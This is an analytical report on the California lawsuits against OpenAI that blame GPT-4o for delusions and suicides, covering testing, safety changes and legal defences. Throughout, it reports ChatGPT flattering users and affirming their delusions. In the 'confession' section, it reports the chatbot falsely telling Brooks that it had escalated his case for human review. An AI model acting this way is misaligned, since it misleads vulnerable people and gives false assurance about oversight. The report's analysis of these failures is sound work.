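The plaintiffs trace the harm to the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. They say Altman moved the launch up to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May, and overruled staff who wanted more time for "red teaming", the deliberate search for ways a system can cause harm. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned evaluation to one week.

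Brooks's lawyers base the one-week figure on unnamed "reports". Their other evidence is stronger on haste than on the exact length of the testing. They quote an OpenAI employee who said the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The company's preparedness team admitted that the process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet the shipping date.

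The lawyers also cite the resignations of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on long-term risks, in the days after the launch. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team lacked computing power. The resignations add little to the claim about testing, because Leike was criticising the company's priorities in general and the lawyers quote nothing from Sutskever about GPT-4o.

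Even if OpenAI rushed the testing, more of it might not have helped Brooks. The preparedness team looks for catastrophic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI still had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, almost a year later, so extending the planned checks by a few months in 2024 would probably not have added one.

The plaintiffs have a better argument about the kind of testing. They point to a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, which suggests that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o on one harmful question at a time. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing to give self-harm instructions in those tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with conversations of several turns. A single-prompt test could not have caught what happened to Brooks, whose first question was harmless. But a 2025 document about a newer model is not a full record of the tests in 2024, and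 the self-harm score does not measure how GPT-4o responded to delusions.

### The gap between the launch and the harm

According to the petition filed in San Francisco Superior Court, the harms began in April 2025, about eleven months after the launch. Brooks had used ChatGPT for nearly two years without trouble, and Irwin for about as long. If hurried testing made the model dangerous from its first day, the delay needs an explanation.

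GPT-4o kept changing. By 2 May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, so the model that Brooks talked to was not the one that OpenAI had tested in May 2024. His lawyers also blame "various model updates and design choices". Some harm may also take months to build up, as Zane Shamblin's parents believe it did with their son. On the present evidence, though, the plaintiffs would do better to rely on how OpenAI tested its updates in spring 2025, because the company has already admitted serious failings in that testing. The hurried launch is more useful as evidence of the company's attitude to safety, and of Altman's personal part in it.

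The timing of the April update doesn't fully match the three cases either. OpenAI had withdrawn it by about 29 April. Brooks's crisis came in May, Irwin's delusions took hold in mid-May, and Madden turned to spiritual questions by June. Irwin might have used the withdrawn version for a few days, but it can't have produced the later replies that the three quote.

Brooks's lawyers respond that the "purported rollback" did not protect him. The Times's reporting gives them some support. According to The Decoder, OpenAI restored the March version, which had sycophancy problems of its own. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, before the April update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GPT-4o was therefore probably too agreeable both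 before and after the withdrawn update.

OpenAI's admission about April is still useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that, shortly before Brooks asked about pi, the company knew of the danger and had no test for it. Brooks will need his transcript and analyses like Adler's to prove that the version he used was defective.

### ChatGPT's "confession"

Brooks confronted ChatGPT on 24 May, after he had stopped believing in the theory. It defended its story at first, but then wrote that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight" and listed what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies. His lawyers take the list as a sign that "the product and OpenAI were aware" of his condition.

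The list doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had read Brooks's messages, although the company's servers held them. ChatGPT could have taken everything on it from the conversation itself, where Brooks had been describing his days for three weeks. The confession has the same weakness as the praise, because ChatGPT told Brooks what he wanted to hear both times, first that he was right and then, when he was angry, that it had done wrong.

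The chatbot also told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review as "a high-severity incident". Adler found this so convincing that he asked OpenAI, his former employer, whether ChatGPT could now do this. The company confirmed that it could not.

Irwin's lawyers attach a similar document to his complaint, a "self-report" dated 27 July in which ChatGPT accepts blame and refers to OpenAI's "internal publications". The report dates the start of his crisis to between 10 and 18 June, about two weeks after he was first admitted to hospital. The lawyers write that his mother asked for the report, while the text says that Irwin requested the accompanying letter to his therapist. These documents may help to show a jury how readily GPT-4o told people what they wanted to hear, but they don't show what OpenAI's records contain or what its employees knew.

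Evidence of what the company knew has to come from people. After several emails from Brooks, a support agent wrote that his experience revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards", but he had already been harmed. The emails to Altman in March came early enough to matter, but they were enthusiastic, and the plaintiffs would have to establish from the company's own files whether anyone at OpenAI recognised them as a warning.

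## OpenAI's answer and the dispute in court

In a brief first response to the seven suits, OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, Fortune reported on 7 November 2025. On the day the suits were filed, it also released a "teen safety blueprint" that promoted new guardrails to policymakers, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). Nearly three weeks later, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to "start with the facts" and to handle such cases with respect. Most of that post is about the Raine case, with one line on the "new legal filings". In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, the company asked people to "reserve judgment", saying that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

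OpenAI makes its more specific arguments in court papers. It filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It has since made one of its main arguments, that ChatGPT is a service, in the coordinated proceeding that includes the seven suits.

### The safety changes of October 2025

Ten days before the suits, OpenAI described safety changes in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped it retrain GPT-5, by then the default model, to recognise distress and avoid affirming delusions. The company had also expanded access to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks, and begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It promised that, before releasing future models, it would test them for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide.

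Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm, 39% fewer in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 42% fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The percentage reductions are relative, and OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-4o failed in these comparisons.

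The automated scores appear to show a larger improvement. On hard conversations about psychosis and related problems, the new GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 92% of the time, against 27% for the previous version. But OpenAI said in a technical addendum that it built the new tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and a new model will tend to look much better on conversations chosen partly because the old one failed them.

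The comparison with GPT-4o still helps the plaintiffs show that a safer design was possible. It proves that OpenAI could build one by October 2025, but not that it could have done so by April, when the alleged harms began. That doubt applies less to break reminders, which hardly depend on a better model.

Altman had written on X in October that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax restrictions in most cases. Axios reported that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who analysed Allan Brooks's chats, wrote in a New York Times op-ed that he had "major questions" about whether the problems were fixed.

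In February 2026 OpenAI announced a "trusted contact" feature, which would let adults choose someone to be notified when they might need support. The Shamblins are asking for something similar, but with compulsory reports to emergency contacts. An optional feature might not have helped their son, who was already avoiding his family.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered the personality people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers kept it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page.

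The announcement does not mention the lawsuits. It came one day before a hearing on whether to combine them, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection. The plaintiffs can argue more strongly from the preceding months, when OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o to paying customers after its own clinicians found the model markedly worse with people in distress, and relied on moving sensitive conversations elsewhere.

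### How many users are in distress

The October post also estimated how many people show signs of distress in their chats. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, a news report from the same week, put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week. One of the post's estimates, 0.15% of users, would therefore be more than 1.2 million people.

| Signs in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
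|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them twice.

These figures show neither that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress nor that it is harmless. A person who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at four in the morning. To find an effect, researchers would have to know how users were doing before they started, or compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots, and the estimates contain neither kind of information.

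The counts are also uncertain because OpenAI has to tolerate some false alarms to catch rare cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400,000 of the 800 million users actually show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 320,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds about 240,000 people, for a total of 560,000. This total matches OpenAI's estimate, but more than two in five of those people would have been flagged wrongly.

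### A service or a product

OpenAI's filings in the coordinated proceeding describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the judge agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail, because strict liability applies to products. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, which gives OpenAI some precedent.

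The families reply that the defects lie in OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). Their best precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a boy's death. In 2025 the federal judge in that case treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features.

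Judges in California have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a state judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product". The same year, a federal judge refused to classify whole platforms and looked at each disputed function separately. These are trial court decisions, so they may persuade the judge in the ChatGPT cases but do not bind him.

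Looking at each function separately would suit the plaintiffs' complaints about memory and the lack of an automatic cut-off, which are identifiable features that OpenAI could change. Flattery is harder to assess this way because it is in the wording of the replies, and nobody programmed any particular sentence. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that when a generative system acts, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why" it makes its choices. This could make it hard to identify a defect and propose a safer alternative.

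The April 2025 update gives the plaintiffs a good answer. OpenAI withdrew the update and itself linked the increase in flattery to changes in its training. A company can know that a training choice makes flattery more common without being able to explain a particular reply.

Even if OpenAI wins this argument, the ordinary negligence claims could survive, because a company can be negligent in providing a service. But the decision in favour of Meta suggests that a judge may also dismiss a negligent design claim on this ground.

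### Misuse, Section 230 and free speech

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that the company relied on its terms of use, which require parental consent for teenagers and prohibit users from bypassing safeguards or using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

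These arguments come from the Raine case. In late November 2025, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reported that the company had not directly responded to the seven newer suits. No later response to them had been found by December 2026.

The misuse defence would fit some of these cases better than others. Only Amaurie Lacey was a minor, and his family seems to have known that he used ChatGPT, since they believed it was helping him. He got past a safeguard by giving an innocent explanation, but his family's lawyers can reply that a safeguard is defective if one sentence can defeat it. Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking openly told the chatbot about their suicide plans. Nothing published about Brooks, Irwin or Hannah Madden suggests that they broke any of these terms.

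The claim of "unforeseeable use" is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. The company had trained the first versions of ChatGPT to decline questions about self-harm, so it must have expected people to ask them.

OpenAI also pleaded Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in the Raine case. This federal law protects online services from civil claims over content that somebody else supplied. Social media companies have used it successfully against claims over their users' posts, but ChatGPT composes its own replies, so it is harder for OpenAI to show that the content came from someone else. Plaintiffs in such cases try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a service's design instead of its content. In May 2026 National Law Review described Section 230 only as a defence that AI companies "may" raise, and there is no sign that OpenAI has pleaded it in the seven suits.

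In their November 2025 petition to the Superior Court of California, the plaintiffs' lawyers also expected OpenAI to invoke the First Amendment in a demurrer, a request to dismiss a claim that would fail even if every alleged fact were true. No such filing by OpenAI has come to light. In *Garcia*, the judge let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The plaintiffs' focus on design is also meant to counter a free speech defense, though a judge may doubt that they can separate a chatbot's design from what it writes.

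### Did ChatGPT cause the harm?

OpenAI also argued in the Raine case that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. He also wrote that trusted people had ignored his requests for help, as Claims Journal (2025) reports from the filing. The Raines rely on different messages, in which they say ChatGPT coached him.

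Both sets of messages could accurately describe what happened. In California, plaintiffs generally have to prove that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only one. Earlier illness therefore doesn't defeat a claim by itself, but it gives OpenAI a rival explanation, which makes the seven people's histories important.

Fortune's early line about users with "no prior mental health issues" fits few of them.

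| Person | Published history before the alleged harm | Does the description fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks | No sign or diagnosis of mental illness, according to his lawyers; the New York Times also reported none | Yes, on present evidence |
| Joe Ceccanti | No psychotic illness, according to his wife; other conditions unclear | In part |
| Jacob Irwin | No psychiatric incidents, according to his lawyers; a note saved by ChatGPT mentions "deep depression" | Doubtful |
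| Amaurie Lacey | No diagnosis or treatment mentioned | Unknown |
| Hannah Madden | Nothing in the lawyers' public summaries | Unknown |
| Zane Shamblin | Mental health issues at times, and suicidal as a teenager | No |
| Joshua Enneking | Turned to ChatGPT to cope with anxiety and suicidal thoughts | No |

The phrase may have come from one case and then been applied to the rest. Fortune quotes Brooks's complaint as stating that he "had no prior mental health illness", a claim about him alone.

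The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in their petition that chatbots can "cause psychosis in unsuspecting users" and can also worsen existing conditions. The scientific papers they cite offer little support for the first claim, and none tests whether GPT-4o caused delusions. One is a 2025 pilot study of chatbots intended to reduce the psychological burden on young cancer patients. Another, from 2021, reviews brain scans of people with schizophrenia or at risk of it, and predates ChatGPT. The most relevant, by De Freitas and colleagues, examines the safety of chatbots in mental health but dates from 2023, before GPT-4o.

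OpenAI's comparison of its models doesn't settle the matter either. The clinicians rated the models' replies without following patients, so they could judge whether GPT-4o answered badly but not how its answers affected people.

The strongest clinical evidence in the seven cases is the opinion of Irwin's psychiatrist that chatbot use had probably driven his psychotic disorder. This is one doctor's judgement of one patient, and it is hard to establish whether the mania or the heavy chatbot use came first. Irwin used ChatGPT intensely in the days before he went to hospital, which could have contributed to his mania. But people who are becoming manic also tend to sleep less and write more, so the mania could have increased his use, or each could have made the other worse.

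When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a symptom, they check whether it fades after the patient stops taking the drug and returns after the patient restarts. Ceccanti stopped using ChatGPT and later resumed, but his history doesn't clearly show whether it caused his crises. Both crises came after he had stopped using it, and between them he went back to it and gave up therapy. Withdrawal from the chatbot, the loss of treatment or an underlying illness could each partly explain what happened.

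Brooks's case best supports the claim that a chatbot started a user's delusions, because ChatGPT supplied much of what he came to believe. With Shamblin and Enneking, ChatGPT more plausibly made an existing danger worse. OpenAI could still be liable if a jury finds that the replies contributed substantially to their deaths.

Expert witnesses will probably disagree about these distinctions. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect both sides to bring *Sargon* challenges, named after a California case that allows judges to exclude speculative expert opinions. Experts on causation are obvious candidates for these challenges because they lack good studies of users over time.

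### From eight cases to 33

On 14 November 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers petitioned to bring their seven suits and the Raines' before one judge. They argued that all eight involved the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT. They estimated that preparing for trial would mean questioning at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. A single judge, they said, could prevent repeated interviews and conflicting rulings. No product liability case over a chatbot had yet gone to trial.

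In December the Judicial Council, which oversees California's courts, assigned a judge to consider the petition, according to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026). OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which was suing OpenAI as executor of a dead woman's estate. The court's order does not give their reasons, but the Raines' case was the oldest and OpenAI had already answered it, so joining it with newer suits was likely to slow it down. OpenAI also had a motion pending to pause proceedings.

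Judge Stephen Murphy heard the petition on 30 January 2026 and granted it on 3 February. His order, on file with the Superior Court of California, covers twelve cases: the original eight, First County Bank's, and three that other plaintiffs had filed in San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. He left out a thirteenth because he had no information that the lawyers had given proper notice of it. He recommended San Francisco as the site and paused every case until a trial judge took over. During the pause, the parties could not pursue challenges to the complaints, so OpenAI could not yet seek a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

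The Judicial Council then approved the coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, and placed it in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. On 12 March, Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported an "initial batch" of ten actions, two fewer than Judge Murphy's order lists.

The proceeding has grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October 2026 and expected them to join it. By 1 December, The San Francisco Focal had counted 33 coordinated suits, which are now before Judge Ethan Schulman.

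In one of the October suits, Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with his 15-year-old son Mathias, who died in April 2026. Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March, more than a month after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary accounts, so he was almost certainly using a newer model. If the allegations are true, the October 2025 changes did not fix the problem. The case also weakens the argument that all the suits concern one version of ChatGPT, although the judge can still separate issues that differ between cases.

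On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. By then, no ruling on the main defences, no trial date and no settlement had been reported in the seven cases.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix write that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users. The nine suits are in separate state courts, outside Judge Schulman's proceeding.
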